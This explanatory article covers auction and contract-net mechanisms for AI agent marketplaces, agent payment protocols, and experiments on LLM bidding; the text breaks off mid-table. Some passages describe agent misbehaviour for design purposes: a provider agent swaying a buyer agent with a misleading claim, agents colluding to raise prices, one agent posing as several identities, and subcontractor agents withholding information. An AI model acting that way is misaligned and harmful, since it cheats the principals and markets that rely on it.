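# Auctions, contract nets and coalition formation for AI agents: how the mechanisms work and how agent marketplaces fail

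## What a market mechanism is, and how AI agents change it

A market mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an allocation (who does or gets what) and a set of payments. Examples include an auction, a shop's price list, and a tender in which a city takes sealed bids for a new road. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Computer scientists adopted them around 1980, when they began to build systems out of several programs and needed a way to divide work among them.

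Today those programs are often AI agents. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending offers or making payments. It acts for a person or firm, called its principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a principal as "the actor on whose behalf an agent acts". A buyer agent wants a task done or information supplied, a provider agent offers to do this, and the market operator sets and enforces the rules. The operator's work is hard because each participant has private information, meaning something the others don't know, such as what a job costs it, what the result is worth to it, or how good it is at the work.

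### One translation, three providers

Suppose a buyer agent's principal, a small firm, needs a legal translation that is worth 100 to it. Provider agents A, B and C would all do the translation equally well, at different costs.

| Provider | Cost | Total gain if it does the job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 30 |

The total gain is the value minus the cost, so the best result is for A to do the job, for a gain of 60. The price doesn't affect this total, only how the firm and A split it. At a price of 50, the firm keeps 50 and A keeps 10; at a price of 90, the firm keeps 10 and A keeps 50. An operator who could see every cost would give the job to A and let A and the firm negotiate the price.

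But the buyer can't see the costs. Suppose it asks each provider to state its cost, then gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays the amount that bidder stated. A has a reason to exaggerate. If A guesses that nobody else can go below 65, it will say 60, and B, which honestly states 55, will get the job. The total gain drops from 60 to 45, and no one receives the difference.

A designer would like the rules to have four properties:

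1. Truthful: reporting private information honestly is a best choice for each participant, whatever the others do. (Textbooks say "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".)
2. Efficient: the allocation is the one with the greatest total value minus cost. Here, A does the job.
3. Voluntary to join: nobody ends up worse off than by staying away. A never works for less than 40, and the firm never pays more than 100.
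4. No subsidy needed: what the buyers pay in covers what the providers take out.

The operator can easily get three of these properties by fixing a price of 60 and drawing lots among the providers willing to work at it. No provider gains by lying about its willingness, nobody loses by joining, and the buyer pays what the provider receives. But A and B both accept, and B wins the draw half the time, so the average gain is 52.5. If the operator lowers the price to 50, only A accepts, which is ideal unless A is busy, in which case nobody takes a job that B could have done at a gain of 45. Getting all four properties at once is much harder, and economists have proved it impossible in some settings.

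A designer has endless possible rules to search through, but the revelation principle narrows the search. If a designer can achieve an outcome with a mechanism in which every participant has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, the designer can also achieve it with a truthful mechanism, in which participants simply report their private information.

The proof starts with an auction in which the price falls from 100 and providers drop out until one remains, which takes the job at the current price. Each provider does best to stay until the price reaches its own cost, so C leaves at 70, B leaves at 55, and A does the job for 55. Providers can instead write down their costs and let the operator run the same auction for them, withdrawing each one at the cost it wrote. If they write their true costs, the result is the same. A false cost can only make the operator withdraw a provider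 too early or too late, so no provider gains by lying.

(There is a weaker version for mechanisms in which a strategy is best only given what the others do. There, honesty is best so long as the others are honest too.)

The principle also implies that if no truthful mechanism can reach a goal, no other protocol in which everyone has such a best strategy can reach it either. But it assumes that participants can find their best strategy and that they trust the operator to follow the rules.

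### What the theory assumes about participants

The classical results assume that participants have stable preferences, choose correctly given the rules, take part under one identity each, and decide independently. People have never fully met these assumptions, and agents built on language models depart from them in different ways.

An agent works from an account of its principal's preferences, pieced together from instructions and past behaviour, and that account can be wrong. Suppose the firm needs the translation for a court filing on Friday, after which it is worth 20, but the agent knows only "worth 100 to us". If A can't deliver before Monday, the agent will honestly report 100 and pay 55 for something worth 20. The mechanism is still truthful, because the agent reports the value it believes, but that value is wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the same point about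 auctions between personal assistants in *Virtual Agent Economies*, where they write that the agents would need deep understanding and precise instructions before they could propose reasonable bids, and that higher bids might need extra approval.

The account may also favor whoever made the agent. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) warns of unreasonable commissions, unfair terms and manipulation of consumers once a few large firms control the agents people shop with. This opinion piece describes a future risk, but it draws attention to the firm behind the agent, which a simple model of buyer and seller leaves out.

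Language most directly undermines the assumption of correct choice. In a textbook auction a bid is a number, but an agent built on a language model reads the whole offer, and C might add a sentence claiming that courts have lately been rejecting its rivals' translations. If that sentence sways the buyer agent, C wins and the gain is 30. Tomašev and colleagues list hallucination, sycophancy and susceptibility to adversarial manipulation among the known flaws that market rules have to allow for. A truthful mechanism still helps, because an agent that doesn't need to strategise has less to get wrong.

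Provider A could pose as three separate providers for very little money, because software is easy to duplicate. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer pays to train an AI system once and can then run millions of instances. Tying each agent to a person is an unsolved problem. Tomašev and four other Google DeepMind researchers later proposed giving every agent a lasting cryptographic identifier linked to a responsible owner, but they concede that such identifiers can be copied and forged, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026).

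AI agents are less independent of one another because developers build many of them from the same few base models. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this may make it easier for such agents to reason about one another. It may also mean that a buyer with three bids has closer to one independent estimate of the price than three.

### Where agent commerce stands in late 2026

An auction among AI agents requires a way for agents from different companies to find and instruct one another, and a way for them to pay. Several competing versions of each now exist.

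The main standard for messages is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025 and then gave to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how it works. An agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its abilities and its address in a standard format. Any other agent can look up the card and send its owner a task, and no person has to arrange the exchange. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, so that a reader can check cryptographically whose card it is. (A signature settles who published the description. Whether the description is true is another matter.)

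*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, April 2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 a year earlier, and production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. These figures come from the standard's promoter, and an organisation can support the standard without running it. The Agentic AI Foundation does name real deployments. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is integrating with phone assistants so that they can start messages and calls. Neither is a market, because the app is already chosen before the assistant contacts it.

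Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes an assistant that her company, the cloud data platform Eon, built from several specialist agents. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. She would still choose A2A again. In a marketplace, the person asking is the principal, and an operator would want the principal's identity attached to every bid.

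The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence that a principal authorised a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The version published with the handover supports what the FIDO Alliance calls "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent buys on its own under instructions its principal approved beforehand. Another protocol, x402, builds payment into the web request, so a program can ask for data and pay for it in the same exchange. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a foundation to govern x402 was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. x402 competes with the Machine Payments Protocol, which is backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, according to the crypto newsletter Unchained. Stripe backs both protocols.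 *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) described the whole field as a land grab as late as December.

The sums are small. On Solana, one of the blockchains it runs on, x402 had handled about 35 million transactions worth about 10 million dollars by mid-July, or about 29 cents each, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete 1.44 billion dollars of US online retail sales end to end this year. It also cites a survey in which 31% of consumers said they would probably let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that the market was in its "early days", with volumes rising week on week but not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic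 commerce partnership*.

Most agents now in use seem to buy through a shop's checkout at the shop's price. Walmart admits approved agents and lets customers cap an agent's spending at 50, 100 or 200 dollars, while Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site. Business purchasing by agents is still being piloted. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a test in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, and each payment left an auditable record. Deals with agents on both sides are rarer still. Anthropic tested such deals among its own staff in Project Deal, where agents closed 186 trades in second-hand goods. OpenAI said on 1 December that it wanted its Dots assistants to talk to one another but was not actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026).

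A2A carries the task and the answer, AP2 records the authorisation, and x402 moves the money, but none of these standards supplies a mechanism for choosing among A, B and C or deciding what the winner gets. Whoever builds the marketplace on top of them has to supply it.

### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote *Virtual Agent Economies* about what happens if nobody makes those choices deliberately. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they classify such economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody built the economy on purpose or it grew unplanned as people adopted the technology. Permeability is how much events inside it can affect the human economy outside, and the reverse.

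An unplanned and fully permeable sandbox is just agents taking part in the existing economy, and the authors think we are heading for something close to that. They worry that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans will often be unable to oversee them in real time. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices, as a warning. In a permeable sandbox, a similar crash would harm people.

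Sealing the sandbox completely would make it useless. Researchers have therefore considered partial barriers, such as market partitions, or a separate currency for agents that people can exchange for ordinary money only under some supervision. But no single operator controls how permeable the sandbox is, and walling off one marketplace does little about the rest.

A year later, the forecast looks right about permeability, since the protocols move ordinary money through cards and stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). "Accidental" fits less well. Although nobody is designing the whole system, standards bodies and retailers are designing parts of it, and Walmart's spending cap is a modest barrier of the kind the paper recommends.

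The paper also sketches a deliberately designed market, based on an auction proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of virtual currency, which agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority slots. The outcome counts as fair if no user would swap their own bundle and leftover currency for anyone else's, which Dworkin called the envy test. The paper doesn't test the proposal experimentally, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge its main problem, which is that a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

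### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify the failures of groups of agents by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. Suppose the firm sends out two buyer agents to be safe, and one hires A while the other hires B. Both do the translation, at a combined cost of 95, and the gain falls from 60 to 5. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The rate means little for current agents, because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the training built in the conflict, but the experiment does show that drivers who are each competent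 alone can still block an ambulance together.

They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different aims where someone could have been better off without making anyone else worse off. For example, if the buyer agent won't pay more than 45 and A won't accept less than 80, the two make no deal and lose a combined gain of 60.

Collusion is cooperation that we don't want. If B agrees to stay out of the falling-clock auction, A wins when C drops out at 70. The firm then pays 70 instead of 55, and its share of the gain falls from 45 to 30. The total gain is still 60, and an operator who checks only whether the cheapest provider got the job will see nothing wrong.

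Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' aims are at odds with the outcome people want and greater capability may make things worse. All three categories concern agents that pursue their objectives competently, so they don't cover a buyer agent that falls for C's story about the courts. Hammond and colleagues discuss incompetence and vulnerability separately, under a list of seven risk factors that runs from information asymmetries to security.

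## Announcing a task and awarding it: the contract net

Before the firm can choose among A, B and C, its buyer agent has to find out that they exist, whether they are available and what they would charge. The classic way to do this is the contract net. An agent called the manager announces a task it needs done. Agents that could do the task, called contractors, send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the one whose bid suits it best.

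Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed the messages for a simulated network of computers that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. Some computers had sensors but little processing power, others had the reverse, and they had to pair themselves up. A central machine could have assigned the pairs, but it would have been a bottleneck, and its failure would have stopped the whole network.

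### The messages

The table sets the sensor example beside the firm's translation.

| Message | In the sensor network | For the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement: the task | Collect signals for a manager at 47°N, 17°E | Translate a 20-page contract into German |
| Announcement: who may bid | Computers in area A that have a sensor | Agents that translate legal German |
| Announcement: what a bid must state | Position, and the name and type of each sensor | Price and delivery time |
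| Announcement: deadline for bids | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 | Noon today |
| Bid | A position and three sensors | 55, by Thursday |
| Award | Use these two sensors | The document and a glossary |
| Report | Features of the signals | The translation |

The announcement contains only a short summary of the task, to keep messages brief. The firm may also not want every translator on the market to read its contract. The manager can award the job as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline. This saves time, but the manager misses any better bid that comes later, and sellers can exploit a buyer agent that prefers the first reply.

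Contractors also choose which announcements to bid on. Each sensor computer ranked the announcements by how near the manager was, and bid to the nearest manager just before the announcement's deadline. The managers chose among the bidders to get a good spread of positions and sensor types. Because information passes both ways, each side can apply its own criteria.

If nobody bids, the manager can find out why by announcing the task again and asking for an immediate answer. Each contractor then either bids or replies that it is busy, is ineligible, or prefers other tasks. The manager waits if they are all busy, and can loosen its requirements if they are all ineligible.

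The contract net allows two shortcuts. A manager that has already chosen a contractor can skip the bidding and send it a "directed" award, which the contractor may refuse with a reason. When most contractors are busy, an idle one can advertise itself, so that managers don't flood the network with announcements that no contractor can answer.

A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those subcontracts. A manager can end a contract at any time with a termination message, and the contractor must then stop work and end all its outstanding subcontracts.

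Smith kept messages to a minimum. A winning bidder could not refuse the award, and the protocol did not notify losing bidders. A computer with several open bids could therefore win two jobs at once, and would then queue them. Smith called these choices tentative, and they were reasonable for a network where the worst result was some delay.

### What the later standard fixed

FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was a Geneva-based association of companies and universities that wrote standards for software agents. Its version of the contract net keeps the binding bids and adds four things that matter more among strangers:

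- Refusal: every agent that receives the call must either make a proposal or refuse. An agent might still stay silent, so the call includes a deadline, and the manager automatically rejects late proposals.
- Rejection: losers get a message, which frees them to commit their time elsewhere.
- Failure: a contractor that can't finish says so. In the 1980 protocol the manager had to detect the failure itself before announcing the task again.
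- Cancellation: the manager can say that it no longer wants the work, and the two sides are supposed to end the contract in a way acceptable to both. The contractor then confirms the cancellation or reports that it has failed.

At any point, an agent can also reply that it didn't understand a message. A companion standard allows further rounds, in which the manager sends a revised call to some of the bidders and drops the rest.

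The standard expressly leaves out the effects of cancelling, which leaves open who pays for a half-finished translation. It also expressly leaves out what happens when one protocol runs inside another, as in subcontracting, which was one of the main attractions of the original contract net.

### Bidding when agents don't share a goal

All the computers in the 1980 network worked on the same problem, and one designer wrote the procedures they used to rank tasks and bids, so none of them had a reason to claim a sensor it lacked. Provider A does have a reason to misstate its cost, as the first section showed, and nothing in the contract net removes it. The protocol specifies which agents exchange messages and when, but it doesn't specify a price.

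Tuomas Sandholm (1993) extended the contract net to agents that serve different owners. His test case was delivery firms whose dispatch centres had overlapping territories, so that one firm's truck often passed near another firm's customer. He had each agent work out its prices from marginal cost, the amount by which a task changes the agent's total bill. If f(S) is the cheapest way for an agent to do a set of tasks S, then:

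- the cost of adding task t is f(S with t) − f(S), which is the least the agent should accept for taking t on;
- the saving from removing t is f(S) − f(S without t), which is the most it should pay another agent to take t away.

A manager announces a task and sets the maximum price at what it would save by not doing the task itself. Another agent bids if its own added cost is lower. Suppose centre 1 would have to make a detour costing 60 for a delivery that centre 2 could make for 15. If centre 1 pays centre 2 any price between 15 and 60, both are better off, and their total cost falls by 45.

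Sandholm ran this on a week of real delivery data from Finland, with five dispatch centres belonging to two companies, and reported considerable savings in transport costs. He set each price halfway between the manager's maximum and the bid, which would be 37.5 in the example. But centre 2 could raise the price to 57.5 by claiming a cost of 55. Sandholm's agents bid their true marginal costs because he programmed them to. Giving agents an incentive to bid honestly requires a payment rule, which the next section covers.

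Marginal cost is also awkward to calculate, because it depends on what else the agent will be doing. Take two agents and two tasks, with these costs:

| | t1 only | t2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Doing both tasks is expensive for either agent, perhaps because it requires a second truck. If agent 2 is idle and both tasks are announced at once, it might bid 20 for t1 and 10 for t2. If it wins both, it is paid 30 for work that costs it 50. A cautious agent would bid 40 for t1 while its bid for t2 was open, because t1 would add 40 to its costs if it also won t2. But it would then lose t1 to any rival bidding 35.

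The Finnish agents mostly took the less cautious course of assuming that none of their open bids would win, and they occasionally had to accept an unprofitable award. When Sandholm allowed each agent only one announcement and one open bid at a time, every agent's costs fell steadily, but negotiation took more rounds.

### Why trading one task at a time gets stuck

Now suppose agent 1 starts with task t2 from the table and agent 2 starts with t1. The total cost is 40, whereas the best assignment costs 20.

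Agent 1 would save 20 by handing over t2. But agent 2 already has t1, so taking t2 would raise its cost from 20 to 50. Agent 2 would need a payment of at least 30, and agent 1 would pay at most 20, so they can't make a deal. The same is true of moving t1 the other way. Any single transfer raises the total cost from 40 to 50, so agents that trade one task at a time, and only when both gain, will stay at 40. Two transfers in a row would lower the total to 20, but one agent would have to take a loss on the first and trust that the second would follow. A swap, in which both tasks change hands in one contract, achieves this in one step.

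Sandholm later distinguished four types of contract:

- A single contract moves one task.
- A cluster contract moves several tasks together. Suppose one firm has two parcels for a remote town and the trip costs 50 whether it carries one or both. Giving away one parcel saves nothing. Giving away both saves 50, and a rival that can add the town to its route for 30 will gladly take them.
- A swap exchanges one task for another.
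- A multi-agent contract moves tasks among three or more agents at once. Suppose that each of three agents holds a task it does for 20, would rather have its neighbour's, which it does for 10, and would need 40 for the third. Any two of them that swap end up with one task at 10 and one at 40, which is worse than the 40 they pay between them now. If all three pass their tasks round the circle, the total falls from 60 to 30.

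Each type of contract lets agents out of some dead ends that the other three don't, and agents that can use all four, but only one type per deal, can still get stuck. Contracts that combine the four types in one deal always lead to the best assignment eventually, but the number of steps can be prohibitive in large problems. With 20 tasks there are more than a million possible bundles. A marketplace that lists jobs one by one, as most do, is therefore likely to settle on assignments that no agent can improve on alone, even though all the agents could do better by changing them together.

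### Leaving a contract for a fee

Binding bids cause another kind of waste when circumstances change after the award. Suppose A has won the translation at 55, the price from the falling auction in the first section, and is then offered an outside job that would earn it a profit of 30, but it can't do both. If A can't cancel the contract, it has to turn down the outside job, even though B could do the translation. But if A can cancel without penalty, the firm can't rely on any award.

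In 1995 Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a compromise, the levelled commitment contract, which either side may leave by paying a fee agreed in advance. Suppose the fee is 10 and A has not yet spent anything on the job. If A leaves, B takes over at 70, the price at which C drops out.

| | A | Firm | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 15 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| A leaves and pays 10 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 75 |
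| A leaves for nothing | 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 |

When A leaves, the total gain rises by 15, but the firm is still 5 worse off than if A had stayed. A fee of 15 would fully compensate the firm, but A would then have no reason to leave.

A fee that is too high prevents useful exits. If the outside job were worth only 20, A would keep 10 after paying the fee, so it would stay for its 15, even though leaving would have raised the total to 65. The fee also gives each side a reason to wait. If A suspects that the firm is about to cancel, A does better by waiting to collect the firm's fee than by leaving first and paying its own.

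### Contract nets for language-model agents

*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to agents built on language models. In this framework, an agent splits its job into subtasks and picks out those that are expensive to run or need a skill it lacks. It then looks for outside agents with the skills needed and compares the cost of hiring one with that of doing the work itself. Its estimate for hiring includes the quoted price, delay, data transfer, the effort of fitting the result back in, and the risk of relying on someone else's agent.

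In 239 simulated runs this cut costs by an average of 41.8%. In a test on 240 real tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the saving was 20.3%. Both models are long out of date and prices have changed since, so the percentages mean little now. A more lasting result is that the saving depended on exploration, a rule by which the agent sometimes chose at random instead of taking the option that looked best. Without this rule, the saving on the real tasks was only 1.9%, probably because an agent that never hires unfamiliar contractors never learns which ones are worth hiring. Bhatt and colleagues treat this dependence as a critical weakness of their algorithm and suggest adaptive thresholds or an intermediary that makes the market.

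They proposed A2A as a possible channel for these deals. Looking up an agent's card and sending it a task amounts to a directed award with no bidding. An operator who wants a contract net has to build it from these pieces, for example by using the cards to test eligibility, sending each eligible agent a small task ("return a bid in this format by noon"), comparing the answers, and sending the real task to the winner. A2A tracks the state of each task, which does part of the job of the contract net's reports. The operator still has to decide whether bids are binding and what the penalty is for breaking one.

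The harder problem is what to put in the bid. A sensor computer either had a sensor or did not, whereas a language model's skills, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, are often qualitative and don't work every time. Price alone is then a poor guide. If p is the chance of success, the buyer's expected gain is p × value − price − (1 − p) × the damage from a failed job. Suppose that a faulty translation in court would cost the firm 50, and that it has two bids:

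| | Price | Chance of success | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 95% | 37.5 |
| New provider D | 35 | 60% | 5 |

D is cheaper by 20 and much the worse choice. But if D can deliver early and the firm can check the work for free, the firm does best to hire D first and turn to A only if D fails, for an expected gain of 40. The ranking depends on delivery time and on whether anyone can recognise a bad translation, so a bid should state at least:

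- the price, and whether it is due if the work fails;
- the chance of success, with evidence for it;
- the delivery time, and a test by which the buyer can accept or reject the result;
- how long the bid stays open, and the fee for leaving;
- whether the bidder will subcontract, and to whom.

Providers have more reason to exaggerate their chance of success than anything else they report. A later section covers how to get them to report it honestly.

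### Too many messages, too few deliveries

If a manager calls on 100 agents under the FIPA rules and 30 of them bid, the agents exchange 230 messages before any work starts: 100 calls, 100 replies and 30 decisions. This traffic is a nuisance in ordinary software, but with language models it is an expense, because every recipient has to process the call and work out a reply. If that costs one cent per agent, the total is a dollar, more than three times the average x402 payment on Solana.

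Congestion can also make itself worse. Sandholm's agents took longer to consider an announcement the more bids they had open, since they had to check whether they could still honour them all. While they checked, more announcements arrived. He solved this by having agents ignore announcements older than a set limit, because the manager would probably have awarded those jobs before a bid could reach it. An operator can also send calls to fewer agents, but this weakens competition. If the shortlist leaves out B, A's price rises to 70.

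Some bids come from agents that can't deliver. The 1980 protocol limited these by letting only idle computers bid, and only on one task at each opportunity. The Finnish agents bid on a job only if they could complete all their work even if every open bid won. Both rules depend on bidders following them voluntarily. A selfish provider with time for two jobs can bid on ten and then drop all but the two most profitable, because the FIPA standard makes proposals binding but sets no penalty for breaking one. The operator can make bidders deposit the exit fee in advance, or cap the number of open bids per provider, though the cap works only if a provider can't pose as several.

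The damage from an abandoned contract depends on when the contractor leaves. The firm needs its translation by Friday, after which it is worth only 20. If A leaves on Monday, B can take over and the firm loses little. If A leaves on Thursday night, no replacement is worth hiring, and the firm loses the 45 it expected to gain. A flat fee of 10 covers less than a quarter of that loss, so the fee should rise as the deadline approaches. Interim reports, which the original protocol allowed, help the manager notice trouble in time to act.

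### Who answers for a subcontractor

Suppose A wins the translation at 55 and subcontracts it to provider E for 35. E then subcontracts it for 25 to F, which never received the firm's announcement. F inserts an invented precedent into the translation, and the firm files the translation in court.

The firm's records show a contract with A. A has a record of E, and only E has a record of F. Splitting the records this way hardly mattered in a network with a shared goal, because every computer would help to trace the fault. Here A can blame E and E can blame F, and the firm has no contract with E or F. F also now holds a confidential document from a firm it has never dealt with.

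Errors accumulate with each handover. If each of three handovers preserves the instructions 90% of the time, they arrive intact 73% of the time. Bhatt and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents working in groups ignored one another's input, withheld information and failed to verify that a task was finished. They add that A2A does not by itself solve the verification problem.

The simplest rule makes A responsible to the firm for all the work it subcontracts. A then has a reason to check E's work, or to avoid hiring E at all. The rule works only if A's principal is identifiable and able to pay. Exit fees also have to be coordinated. If the firm can cancel by paying A 10, but A must then pay E 15, A loses 5 through no fault of its own.

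The firm would also want to see what subcontractors further down the chain are doing. Smith's contract record had a slot for extra recipients of a report, and an operator could require every subcontractor to list the original buyer there. This would take extra work on A2A because, as Schifter found, the protocol doesn't pass on the requester's identity.

An operator could avoid all this by banning subcontracting, but the ban would also prevent subcontracts that increase the total gain. If F can do the work properly for 20, half of A's cost, the total gain is 80 with F and 60 under the ban.

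## Setting the price by auction

The contract net brings three bids to the firm's buyer agent, but it doesn't settle what the winner receives. For that the market operator needs a payment rule. When sellers compete to supply a buyer and low bids win, economists speak of a reverse auction, and it usually has one of two payment rules:

- First-price: the lowest bidder gets the job and receives the amount it bid.
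- Second-price: the lowest bidder gets the job and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid.

If A, B and C bid their true costs of 40, 55 and 70, A wins under either rule. It receives 55 under the second-price rule, for a profit of 15, as it did in the falling-clock auction in the first section. Under the first-price rule it receives 40 and makes no profit, so A won't bid its true cost in a first-price auction.

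The firm can also announce a reserve, the most it will pay, which works like one more bid. If A were the only bidder and the reserve were 100, the second-price rule would pay A 100. (All this assumes equally good translations. A "scoring auction" ranks bids on price and quality together, but it needs honest reports of quality, which a later section covers.)

### Why honesty is safe in a second-price auction

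A provider has cost c, and r is the lower of the reserve price and the lowest rival bid. The provider doesn't know r and can't change it.

1. If the provider bids less than r, it wins, receives r and makes r − c. If it bids more than r, it loses and makes nothing. Its own bid appears in neither amount, so the bid decides only whether it wins.
2. Suppose r is above c, so that winning is profitable. A bid of c wins. A lower bid also wins, at the same price. A higher bid either wins at the same price or loses a profitable job.
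3. Suppose r is below c, so that winning means a loss. A bid of c loses the auction, which costs nothing. A higher bid loses it too. A lower bid either loses it or wins the job at a loss.
4. If r equals c, winning makes nothing, and the bid doesn't matter.

No bid ever does better than c, whatever the rivals do. Here are A and B trying out other bids while everyone else is honest:

| | Bids too low | Bids its cost | Bids too high |
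|---|---|---|---|
| A (cost 40, r = 55) | 30: makes 15 | 40: makes 15 | 60: makes 0 |
| B (cost 55, r = 40) | 35: loses 15 | 55: makes 0 | 65: makes 0 |

William Vickrey published this argument in 1961, and it covers only the providers. The firm can still gain by understating what the job is worth to it. With a reserve of 45, it pays A 45 instead of 55. But if A is busy, nobody does the translation, just as with the fixed price of 50 in the first section.

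### Why a first-price bidder has to guess

Under the first-price rule, a provider with cost c that bids b has an expected profit of (b − c) × the chance that b wins. A higher bid raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning, and the best bid depends on what rivals will bid.

Suppose A, whose cost is 40, thinks the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 90. A bid of b in that range wins with probability (90 − b)/40, so A's expected profit is (b − 40)(90 − b)/40, which is highest at b = 65. If A instead thinks the range is 45 to 65, its best bid is 52.5, even though its cost is the same. Economists call this adjustment shading. Sellers shade upwards from their cost, and buyers in an ordinary auction shade downwards from their value. If A guesses too high, it loses the job to B, as in the first section.

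Suppose it is common knowledge that the three providers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If each provider bids its cost plus a third of the distance from its cost to 100, none can gain by changing only its own bid. A bids 60, B bids 70 and C bids 80, so the firm pays A 60. Under the second-price rule it would have paid 55, B's cost. But averaged over all the pairs of rivals that A could beat, the second-price rule also pays A 60. So in this textbook case the firm can't expect to save money by choosing one rule over the other, though providers don't have to guess how their rivals will bid under the second-price rule.

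Some advertising platforms and marketplaces show bidders the estimated chance of winning at each price. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave such estimates to six small reasoning models acting as buyers. Each model was told what the item was worth to it and had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit from five or seven options. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at 768 tokens, wrong answers cost the models 7–17% of the surplus that an exact calculator earned on the eBay data. The mistakes tended towards the highest bid on the list, which models sometimes chose even after writing down figures that ranked another bid first. With up to 4,096 tokens, the five models tested at that limit recovered 91–100% of the calculator's lead over bidding without reasoning, for about a cent or less per decision.

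A line of ordinary code can do this multiplication without error. Khaleti and colleagues reply that real agents also have to weigh factors that such code can't handle, such as a principal's notes or how fast to spend a budget. That is a good reason to keep the agent involved and to give it the result of the multiplication.

### Open formats, and honesty that is easy to see

Both payment rules have an open-auction counterpart. The second-price auction corresponds to a falling clock, on which each provider stays until the price reaches its cost. The first-price auction corresponds to a clock that rises from zero until some provider takes the job, because a provider learns nothing about its rivals until the auction is over.

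Sealed bids require less communication than a falling clock. The operator asks each of our three providers for one bid, whereas a clock that falls from 100 in steps of 1 requires more than 100 questions. But providers must trust the operator more with sealed bids, because an operator that has seen A's bid of 40 can invent a rival bid of 41 and pay A 41. With a falling clock, the operator could still invent a rival that stays in, but it wouldn't know when A was about to drop out. If the clock also shows who has left, providers who are unsure of their costs can learn from one another, and members of a bidding ring can check that the others are keeping to their agreement.

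Another advantage of the falling clock is that it is "obviously strategy-proof", a term the economist Shengwu Li coined in 2017. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) defines this to mean that, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

Suppose the clock stands at 60. If A leaves now, it makes exactly zero. If it stays and continues honestly, it will leave at 40 at the latest, so it makes at least zero, and leaving now can't be better. Once the price drops below 40, leaving makes zero and staying makes zero at best. A can work this out without considering B or C.

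In the sealed second-price auction, A never does better by bidding an inflated 50 than an honest 40, but to see this it has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. The four-step proof makes that comparison, but a limited reasoner may not. Bidding 50 might look attractive if A compares only the worst outcome of bidding 40, which is a profit of zero if somebody bids 35, with the best outcome of bidding 50, which is a profit of 60 if nobody else bids and A receives the reserve of 100.

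Some truthful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. A standard procedure for matching students to schools, for example, has one only if the schools' priorities fit certain patterns.

### How language models bid

In nearly all the experiments, the agents buy instead of sell, so an agent that bids below its value makes the same mistake as a provider that asks for more than its cost.

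The early work is now mostly of historical interest. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes AucArena, a 2023 test bed in which language models bid in open ascending auctions. It reports large gaps between models, but their only outside opponent followed a fixed rule. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in first-price auctions between two agents, changing the prompt wording raised bids from well below value to almost the full value and cut the bidders' average profit from 11.5% of the value to 0.6%.

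Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven auction formats, with three bidders in each auction. The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The column for people was reconstructed from published experiments.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
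|---|---|---|---|---|---|
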